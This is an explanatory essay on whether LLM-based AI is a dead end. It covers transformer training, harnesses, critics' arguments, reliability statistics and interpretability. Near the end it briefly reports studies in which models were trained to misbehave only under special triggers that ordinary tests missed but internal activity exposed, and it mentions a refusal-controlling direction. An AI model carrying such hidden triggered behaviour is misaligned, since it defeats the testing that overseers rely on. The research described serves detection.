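# Is current AI a dead end? The argument that existing architectures and tools cannot be repurposed for systems that work

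## How current AI systems are built and why some call them a dead end

Most AI systems in wide use in 2026 are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions and reason. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude are examples. Ordinary software around the model lets it search the web, run programs and keep notes. These systems write working software and have helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Some well-known researchers nevertheless regard the approach as a dead end. They think that more data and computing power will not make these systems work as they should, and that the field will have to start again with a different approach.

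### Weights and how training sets them

A neural network consists of a great many simple units, or nodes. Each node takes in several numbers and gives out one. It multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed rule, the activation function. For a node with two inputs this comes to

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b one more adjustable number and f the activation function. A simple choice of f leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take weights of 0.5 and −1, with b at zero. Inputs of 4 and 1 give a sum of 1, and the node puts out 1. Inputs of 4 and 3 give −1, and the node puts out 0. The nodes stand in layers, and each layer feeds the next.

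Engineers settle the wiring and the activation function beforehand. What the finished network does depends almost entirely on the weights, as Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University in Leicester and one of the critics, explains in his own account of the technology. Nobody sets those weights by hand. They start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them. A program runs an example through the network and computes a single number, the loss L, which is high when the output is bad. It then works out, for every weight, how steeply L would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

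new w = old w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

The learning rate, η, sets the step size. After enough repetitions, the network does its task well, using billions of numbers that none of its makers wrote.

### The transformer

Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), the usual choice for text before then was the recurrent network, which read one word at a time and compressed everything so far into a fixed-length list of numbers. Over a whole novel, later text would overwrite information from the early chapters. Reading word by word also made it hard to spread training over many processors. A transformer processes all positions in a text at once, without keeping a running summary.

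The text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean.

The next step, attention, lets each position draw information from the others. From every token's vector the network computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query q with the key k of each position up to and including its own, and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

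share of position j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all the positions in the comparison. The network then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. For example, the word "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can strip out the animal features. Ordinary layers of nodes then process each vector further, and the whole block repeats. The largest model described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) has 61 such layers, each with 48 attention comparisons side by side, and about 379 billion weights in all. A final layer scores every token in a vocabulary of about 250,000, and the same kind of formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

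Designers keep changing parts of the transformer. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, reworked attention so that the larger of its two new models needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor needed with a million tokens of context. Both new models keep the transformer's overall design.

### Pretraining and the stages after it

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes existing text and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. A model that gave the right token 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Developers can use so much text because the correct answer is always the next token, so no human has to label anything. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of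 web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, about 10 trillion of which other models had generated. DeepSeek-AI used 33 trillion tokens for its largest model.

Pretraining uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. After pretraining, the K2 Team trained its model on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. This stage also extended the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) to about half a million tokens.

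A model at this point continues texts, which is not the same as answering questions. Developers therefore tune it on examples of instructions paired with good replies. They also train it on human feedback. Raters mark which outputs come closest to the desired behaviour, and training makes such outputs more likely. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces this method from OpenAI's InstructGPT to ChatGPT, which brought it to the general public in November 2022.

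The newer part of training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model tries a problem, an automatic check scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The K2 Team did this separately in five fields, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. In each field the model acted in a setting such as a search engine, a sealed-off computer or a simulated user. The team then merged the five resulting specialists into one model by combining their weights, which took minutes. DeepSeek-AI also trained specialists, but then trained a single model to match their outputs. In both cases, the specialists were trained on whether their attempts succeeded, whereas pretraining teaches a model to predict the tokens in existing text.

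This training produces the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to refine their reasoning, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation on each token. Each intermediate token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can make thousands of passes through the network for a hard problem and only a few for an easy one.

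### The harness

By itself, a model only turns text (and in many cases images) into more text. To act on anything, it needs a harness, the software around it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The core of the harness is a loop. The harness sends the model the current state of the task and checks the reply for requests to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a test. It carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task is complete. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) also lists a component that selects what goes into the limited context window and a memory that carries progress from one session to the next.

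Much of the recent engineering has gone into memory. When a long job filled the context window, harnesses used to have the model summarise its work, and the summary could leave out why an earlier repair had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can instead keep notes across windows and search the old ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The software around a model, or harness, can substantially change its benchmark scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reports 43.5% for its model alone and 56.0% with tools. The gap is wider on ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in small game worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) records that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the organisation behind the test and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI says its harness changes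 two settings to match real use more closely and does not target the test. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software with the top result. That is only partly fair, because OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8%, according to *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (Pixel Magazine, 2026), so much of the improvement came with the new weights. Model and harness are also becoming harder to separate, because developers now train leading models with particular harnesses.

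### One question from tokens to answer

Suppose someone types, "What is the capital of the state that Dallas is in?" The harness places the question in a longer text that contains the provider's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps notes from earlier conversations. A small program cuts this text into tokens, and the network looks up a vector for each token.

The vectors then pass through the layers. Keller and Eisenmann report a 2025 experiment in which Ameisen and colleagues gave a question of this sort to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by present standards, and traced which internal features fed into which. The method yields readable results for only some prompts. In this case, it showed that the network got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, without writing down the step in between. At the last position, the network outputs its probabilities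 for the next token, with "Austin" far ahead. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the model produces a marker that ends the reply.

A reasoning model may write a line or two of intermediate steps before it answers, though this makes little difference for the Dallas question. If the question were about today's weather in that capital, the answer could not be in the model's weights, so the model would write a search request. The harness would run the search and add the results to the model's input, and the model would use them to write its reply.

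"Current AI" in December 2026 means this whole assembly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a practical agent is best understood as a model operating inside a harness, and by the middle of the year companies were judging their new flagship models mainly on long tasks with tools. Many dead-end arguments are about an older system with fewer parts. Keller and Eisenmann quote David Leslie's 2023 argument that LLMs "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". That is a defensible description of the pretraining objective, but it leaves out the tools and the training that rewards success, so a conclusion about today's systems needs a further argument. The critics can reply that pretraining still takes most of the computing power, and that nothing in the harness changes the network inside it. An objection to the network itself, such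 as that nobody can read its weights, is as strong against the assembly as against the bare model, unless another part of the assembly makes up for the defect.

### The critics and what each finds missing

Boiten worked for twenty years on formal methods, the use of mathematics and logic to verify that software meets its specification. He thinks current AI lacks parts that engineers can understand and check one at a time. He believes that generative AI systems "represent a dead end", though he would be happy to be proved wrong.

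Yann LeCun, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern neural networks, gave the same warning in a New York Times interview that NYU (2026) summarised in January. He says LLMs lack an adequate world model, an internal picture of a situation that a system could use to predict what will happen next. He calls for architectures that better understand the physical world.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks current AI lacks learning from experience. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that LLMs imitate people and, without a goal of their own, are "starting in the wrong place". Patel objected that reinforcement learning already gives them goals, such as solving a mathematics problem. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to computation, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn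 the consequences of its actions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that he has campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system adapts to something new, and he has long found LLMs weak at this. But after Astra's result, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

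These people disagree about what is wrong with current AI, and some of their remedies conflict. Marcus's symbols belong to a tradition that Sutton watched fail. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton traces his best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson", partly to the symbolic AI of earlier decades, and describes it as a warning not to let human knowledge distract from methods that improve with more computation. Boiten, by contrast, has hopes for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, and would keep today's systems as components wherever something else can reliably catch their errors. They also disagree about how much of the present work a successor could use. Khurram Javed, who founded a company called Oak Lab with Sutton, accepts pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards. But he would train a new network from scratch rather than start from an existing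 model, because his algorithms have to learn how to learn while the network is taking in its first knowledge.

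## What "dead end", "works" and "repurposed" mean

Javed would keep neural networks and discard every existing set of weights. A company that has spent billions on its weights could fairly call that starting over, while a researcher who has worked on neural networks for thirty years would probably call it a continuation of the same work. Much of the argument about dead ends is about wording like this, and most of the confusion is over the terms "dead end", "works" and "repurposed".

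### Works: capable or dependable

A system is capable of a task if it can do the task at least some of the time. It is dependable if people know its failure rate and that rate is low enough for the use they have in mind.

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an airline and gets 90% of them right. If it tries one request five times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 99.999%, so the agent is plainly capable of the job. But the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A clerk who reads each draft before sending it would find the agent useful, but without that check one customer in ten would get the wrong answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between assistants and unattended systems.

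It also matters which tenth goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and score its consistency as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Imagine that the airline's agent always fails on requests involving two currencies and never fails on anything else. Every task then scores 1, and the airline can send those requests to a person. If the agent instead fails at random on one run in ten, whatever the request, every task scores 0.64 and nobody knows which answers to check. The accuracy is 90% in both cases. (An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is only a part of being dependable.)

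The same researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and deliberately made tools fail. Over the two years, accuracy rose a great deal and overall reliability only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0% and the reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrower, but it can still be seen as large, because the shortfall from a perfect score more than halves, from 0.31 to 0.13. On the assistant tasks, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra or anything later.

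A formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a feel for the distance between the two meanings. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds with probability p:

length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and β is, for illustration, 1, the length for 80% success is two hours, for 99% about five minutes, and for 99.9% under half a minute. The last two figures are not measurements, because a fitted curve is a poor guide that far into its tail. But they show how a system can complete eight-hour tasks half the time and still be unfit for a use that allows only one failure in a thousand. Some uses allow far fewer. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's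 target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Boiten uses "works" to mean "is dependable" when he calls generative AI a dead end. He points out that when a system's outputs vary from run to run, a correct answer in a test shows that the system can respond correctly, but not that it will do so often enough. Sutton and Chollet are mostly concerned with capability. An AI proof of a famous conjecture is therefore evidence against a critic who thought such systems could not do original mathematics, but it is little evidence that they are dependable.

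### Dead end: three strengths

The weakest form of the dead-end claim is that current systems will not work just because developers give them more data, weights and computing power. Developers act as if they accept this, since they have also added reinforcement learning, tools and memory.

The middle form of the claim is that a working system could keep the existing network but needs a kind of component that current systems lack. This might be a part that checks answers by explicit rules, or a way to keep learning after release.

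In the strongest form of the claim, nothing important carries over from current AI. The field would have to go back and build on something else, and today's models would be no help in doing so, however good they are.

The strongest form implies that scale alone will not be enough. But scale alone could fall short even if the strongest form is false, and people often mistakenly infer the strong claim from the weak one.

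### Repurposed: five layers of reuse

"Nothing important" needs a list of what there is to carry over. A new system could keep any of five layers.

| Layer | What it includes | A change that would drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Processors, data centres, programming tools, harnesses | Leaving digital computers altogether |
| Gradient-trained networks | Layers of weighted nodes, adjusted by following the slope of a loss | A system made entirely of hand-written rules |
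| The transformer | Attention between positions in a sequence | A return to recurrent networks |
| Training objective and data | Predicting the next token of existing text, then reward on checkable tasks | Learning only from a robot's own experience |
| Trained weights | The numbers in a finished model | Training a new model from random weights |

The list is only roughly in order of depth. For instance, a new kind of network could learn from the same text, but old weights are of little use without a design similar to the old one.

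Discarding the trained weights cannot by itself count as starting over, because developers do that whenever they pretrain a new model. Replacing the transformer cannot count either, unless the 2017 move from recurrent networks to transformers also counts, and few people describe that move as abandoning neural networks. The training objective has already changed in part, with the addition of reinforcement learning. Keeping the hardware is very weak evidence of repurposing, since nearly every rival approach would also run on computers.

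The natural dividing line is therefore the role that gradient-trained networks play in a new system. If they still perform a large share of its functions, the field has repurposed what it had, however much else is different. The field has started over if the system drops them or keeps them only for a minor job. A network joined to a proof checker counts as repurposing.

Where to draw the line is partly a choice. An investor who cares about the value of existing models would draw it at the weights. A designer might reasonably say that a system with a new architecture, a new objective and new weights is a new thing, whatever procedure trained it. But the line should not move partway through an argument, as it does when someone shows that the weights are useless and concludes that neural networks are too.

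### The argument in its strongest form

The strongest form of the dead-end argument concerns some property P, such as having separable parts or a model of the world.

- **Need:** every system that works has P.
- **Lack:** current systems do not have P, by their nature, so no amount of extra size or data would give it to them.
- **No addition:** nobody can supply P by changing or supplementing current systems, as long as gradient-trained networks still do much of the work.

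It follows that no current system works, and that no system repurposed from one ever will. Suppose that a system of either kind did work. It would then have P, by Need. But Lack rules that out if it is a current system, and No addition rules it out if someone made it by repurposing one. The argument is therefore valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

The argument is valid only if P and "works" mean the same thing throughout. It is easy to establish Need for a modest version of a property and Lack for a demanding one. For example, users may need answers that are rarely wrong, but a proof that answers will sometimes be wrong does not show that a system fails to meet that need.

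It is also hard to establish what general intelligence requires, because people are the only example anyone can study, and a trait they have may not be necessary. Flight, for instance, doesn't require flapping wings, even though every flying bird flaps them. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) tries to avoid mistaking human traits for requirements. He lists a property only if he thinks any general intelligence would need it, whether or not it resembled a human one. His list has 23 properties, including causal reasoning and a body. He concludes that neither any single architectural advance nor scaling alone will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

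Even if he is right, several advances combined with existing networks might still produce a system that works. Bakshi allows that architectures already under development may close some of the gaps he identifies. "Scaling is not enough" supports at most the premises Need and Lack, which could both be true of a system that lacks only one part.

### Hard cases

The perceptron is an exact example of this. It was an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made its limits famous in a book of 1969. Consider a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the output node should switch on when exactly one input is 1. The node switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

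- both inputs 0: b ≤ 0
- only the first is 1: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second is 1: w₂ + b > 0
- both inputs 1: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both. Extra output nodes do not help, because each must meet the same four conditions.

Adding a layer of two nodes between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Both nodes use the activation function that turns negative sums into zero. The first computes x₁ + x₂, the second computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the output is the first result minus twice the second. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required.

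For this task, then, Need and Lack were both true of the single-layer perceptron, Lack provably so, and No addition was false. The successor kept weighted nodes that learn from examples, but it needed a different training procedure because a node that is simply on or off gives gradient descent no slope to follow. A critic in 1969 would have been right to say that larger perceptrons would never be enough, but badly wrong to add that the field must give up networks of weighted nodes.

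Rule-based expert systems come closer to a true dead end. Their makers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into "if this, then that" rules. In an essay on the history of AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe one school that used computers to manipulate symbols and relied on logic, and a rival school that used them to model the brain and relied on statistics and learning. Expert systems belonged to the first. When researchers switched to neural networks for speech, vision and translation, they reused the computers but almost none of the rules.

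Even so, parts of the symbolic tradition came back. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) traces this through game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves using rules and stored games. The later chess engine Stockfish began with a similar search and then added a neural network. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a neural network with tree search from the start.

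Sublime himself argues that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, partly because any change of architecture produces a new network that has to learn again from scratch. This is weak support for No addition because it concerns the trained weights, the layer that developers replace most readily. It isn't always true of the weights either, since engineers have attached image-reading networks to language models that were already trained. He also argues that gradient-based learning has no place for hard rules. That may be true of the learning itself, but AlphaGo combined learned networks with a tree search written by programmers, and the combination worked.

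Whether airships were a dead end depends on the goal. They worked for carrying passengers through the air, but not for carrying them at 900 kilometres an hour, because a bigger gas bag provides more lift but also more drag. An airship floats because it weighs less than the air it displaces, while an aeroplane's wings push air downwards as they move through it. Engines, propellers and light metal frames were useful in both, but the airship's source of lift was not, and most people would say that was the part that mattered. Someone who calls LLMs the airships of AI therefore needs to explain which essential part of an LLM, like the airship's gas, can't be reused in a system that works.

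### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus thought that the AI of his own day was in this position. His attack began with a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and AI", which *AI prediction case study 2* describes as famously combative. He called his opponents' mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, according to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The fallacy is to assume that the earliest programs were already on an unbroken path to AI, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

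The monkey analogy rightly shows that progress so far does not guarantee success, but it does not show that any particular approach is a dead end. A sceptic could have used the same analogy against the Wright brothers in 1903, when their first powered flight lasted twelve seconds and covered about 37 metres. Sixteen years later, an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping.

People working on a method cannot easily tell which case they are in, because the obvious measure of progress rises in both. The monkey gets higher with every branch, and a rising benchmark score likewise does not show whether the method has a ceiling. The best evidence of a ceiling is a reason that does not depend on the method's current performance, such as the four conditions on the perceptron's weights.

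Without proof that an approach is a dead end, it helps to look at what its remaining failures have in common. Early machine translation improved quickly at first because replacing words one at a time from a dictionary is easy. The remaining errors were mostly about context, such as which of a word's meanings the writer intended, and a longer dictionary didn't fix them. That pattern was a good sign that word-by-word replacement was a dead end.

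But Dreyfus applied similar reasoning to chess, and it misled him. He argued that strong players notice a promising part of the board without going through every move, whereas a computer has to count out possibilities that multiply at each turn. He classed chess among the activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent. Dreyfus was right that the machine's method differed from the human one, but the difference didn't stop Deep Blue from winning by examining 200 million positions a second.

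Critics can reduce the guesswork by saying in advance what the approach will fail at and why. Bakshi makes five predictions, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would count against his argument. If systems fail several such tests while improving at everything else, the proposed barrier deserves to be taken seriously. If they keep passing and the critic keeps proposing new tests, the case for a ceiling weakens, although it never disappears entirely.

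### Where the critics stand

Few of the well-known critics hold the strongest form of the argument. Boiten hopes for hybrids, which puts him with Marcus at the middle strength, and he would also "love to see" neural networks built from separable parts. LeCun and Sutton want deeper changes, but both would keep using neural networks. Bakshi rules out scale and any single fix but leaves other options open. Sublime comes closest to rejecting neural networks outright, though he expects deep learning to remain the dominant technology for decades.

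Dreyfus's 1965 argument is the clearest example of the strongest form of the claim. He thought that existing programs would not lead to truly intelligent machines, and that such machines might have to be something other than digital computers, in which case even the hardware could not be reused. He was largely right about the programs, but the systems that now translate and converse run on digital computers.

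Landgrebe and Smith (2023) make a different claim that sounds even stronger. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that no software of any kind will ever match human intelligence, or even that of a crow, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They say the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They argue that nobody can build such a model for a complex system like the brain, so AGI is impossible.

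The argument depends mostly on its first step. Today's developers did not build their models by emulating a brain, yet AI systems have matched or beaten people at many tasks. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that performing these tasks is still not general intelligence, but then they need to explain why general intelligence would require emulation. One reason they offer, examined in a review on Philosophie.ch (2023), is that people cope with complex systems around them, and a machine could do so only by modelling those systems adequately and as a whole. But people manage in traffic and bad weather without any such model, so it is not obvious why a machine would need one.

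The step from emulation to prediction is doubtful too. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) objects that the book shows at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that a perfect model may not be necessary. Weather models cannot predict next month's storms, but they still produce realistic weather when run that far ahead. Similarly, an artificial mind would need to behave intelligently, but it would not need to match what a particular person would have done.

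Landgrebe and Smith's claim also doesn't support the advice to start again. Calling current AI a dead end implies that some other approach would work. If no computer program could ever do the job, a replacement for neural networks would also fail unless it was something other than a computer program.

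## Whether a system without separable parts can be engineered to be reliable

Boiten's argument that current AI is a dead end comes from software engineering. Engineers make large programs reliable by dividing them into parts, and he thinks a neural network has no parts that engineers could use this way. In his version of the argument, "works" means "is dependable", and the property P is compositionality, which means that people can understand and check a whole from its parts and how they fit together.

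### Boiten's case

Suppose an ordinary program, rather than an AI agent, handles the airline's refunds. One function looks up the fare rules, another converts currencies and a third works out the amount. Each has a specification stating what it must return for every permitted input. If each function handles 1,000 kinds of input, a team can check them separately with 3,000 tests. Without the division, the team might have to test all one billion combinations. Different people can write the functions at the same time, and another project can reuse the currency converter without anyone reading its code. When a refund is wrong, somebody finds the faulty function, repairs it and reruns its tests.

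Boiten argues that a large network allows none of this, because its behaviour is emergent. The formula for each node is exact and simple, but neither the formulas nor the wiring do much to explain what the network does as a whole. He regards "emergent" and "compositional" as almost exact opposites, and several things follow:

- Nobody can develop the network in pieces, or take a piece out and reuse it.
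- Nobody can test a piece on its own, because the entire system takes part in every computation.
- Test coverage means nothing. In an ordinary program, engineers can count how much of the code their tests have run, but in a network almost any question runs all of it.
- Repairs are not local. Retraining that corrects one error may cause others, and they are hard to find.

A system without separable parts can only be tested as a whole, and there are far too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible inputs of just ten tokens. Adding a human supervisor helps less than it seems to, because the supervisor can judge an output only by working through the problem from scratch.

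Boiten concludes that professionals should keep such systems out of any serious application. In an article that appeared in December 2024, according to Best of AI's *Does current AI represent a dead end?* (2024), he also predicts that exponential increases in data and effort will bring modest gains in "impressive plausibility" but "no foundational increase in reliability". The first part of this prediction has held up poorly, since systems that write working software have gained more than plausibility. The second part is harder to judge. Rabanser and colleagues found reliability rising more slowly than accuracy, but the word "foundational" suggests that Boiten cares less about the failure rate than about the grounds for trusting it.

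He makes exceptions for hybrids, such as a neural network combined with a theorem prover or ordinary data retrieval, and for components that do a limited job and whose errors something else can catch. He also accepts networks in fields like weather forecasting, where people never expected certainty.

### What a clean test record shows

Boiten calls whole-system testing "a drop in the ocean", and it can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. However, the accuracy of a statistical test does not depend on that share, just as an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

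Suppose a system fails on a share p of the requests it gets in real use. If a tester draws n of those requests at random, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the tester rules out every p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline value is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tests, and a single failure along the way raises that to about 47,000. The number of possible inputs appears nowhere in the formula.

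A developer can put 30,000 requests to a language model quite quickly, but it is harder to make the results meaningful. The requests have to resemble those the system will meet in use, and a random sample does not represent a fraudster who hunts for the one wording that unlocks a refund. Somebody also has to mark the answers, and if the markers miss one error in every thousand answers, a clean record is little evidence that the system's error rate is as low as 1 in 10,000. The results also apply only to the version tested, so a new set of weights strictly needs a new test.

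For the most demanding uses, testing a system for long enough to demonstrate its reliability is impractical. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years.

### Ordinary software has the same problem

All of this applies to other software too. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a control program that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such a program would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. The paper finds an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing it against the same requirement takes only 1.3 years. The exception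 doesn't cover flight controllers, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether debugging offers a shortcut. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

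Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Using the majority answer from three language models probably has the same problem, perhaps more severely, because the models have learned from much of the same text.

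In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit another way. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, should give it this chance of surviving another t hours:

chance of no failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, then, the odds of another 1,000 are only even. Greater confidence is justified only if there were good reasons to trust the program beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual reasons, including a simple design, a developer's good record and mathematical proof, and found each too weak for the strictest requirements. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11/12, or about 92%. They concluded that nobody could show, before use,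 that a complex program meets such requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Some complex systems have still proved extremely reliable. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, though people knew this only from long use of many copies. A popular AI service that handles 100 million requests a day could in principle establish a very low failure rate within a week. But its users would be the test subjects, somebody would have to notice the failures, and developers replace their models every few months.

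The testing arithmetic applies to other software too, but networks offer much less evidence to add to the tests. A programmer can argue that a short, well-structured program is probably free of faults, and that a change to one function leaves the others alone. Nobody can yet argue this about a network with billions of weights. The difference is still one of degree. Littlewood and Strigini found that fixes to some large, old programs were as likely to do harm as good, and Boiten himself says that formal methods have struggled with security and resource use, which depend on the whole program.

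How much that evidence matters depends on how reliable the system must be. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Tests alone can support that figure, whether or not the system has separable parts. If the requirement is one failure in a billion hours, no one can show in advance that even well-structured software meets it. Boiten's premise that dependable systems must be compositional is most convincing between these two levels, where tests alone are not enough but a good argument from the design could still supply the missing evidence.

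Tests can also cover a wider range than before. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt had shifted to whether the simulation and the scoring of results could be trusted. They also rejected a single numerical limit for all software, because the reliability people can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect.

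### Parts inside trained networks

Boiten writes that current AI systems have "no internal structure that relates meaningfully to their functionality". Researchers can test this premise, Lack, through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field's results in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

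Because one node may respond to several unrelated things, researchers search for features, which are patterns of activity across many nodes that each stand for one concept. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few items from a very long list. If the method succeeds, an item on the list might stand for a breed of dog or a fault in code. A circuit is a set of connected features or other components that carry out a recognisable procedure, such as going from Dallas to Texas and then to the state's capital, Austin.

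These methods have revealed much structure that nobody designed. The early layers of image networks detect edges, and later layers respond to more complex patterns. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a single direction in a model's activity controlled whether it refused a request. In others they cite, researchers trained models to behave badly only in special circumstances. Ordinary tests missed this behavior, but it could be detected from the models' internal activity. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's researchers reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can describe and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing.

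Taken literally, Boiten's statement is false, because gradient descent produces internal parts with recognisable functions. But to rely on a part, an engineer needs to know what it does on every input it might receive, and that nothing else in the system will interfere with it. Interpretability research is a long way from establishing either.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, its account of the method behind the Dallas example, that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short and simple prompts. Some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. Barez and colleagues report that preparing one such tool for a model with nine billion weights can also take thousands of hours of processor time, and the largest models have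 many times more weights. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most of the field's successes concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that few have led to concrete improvements in performance.

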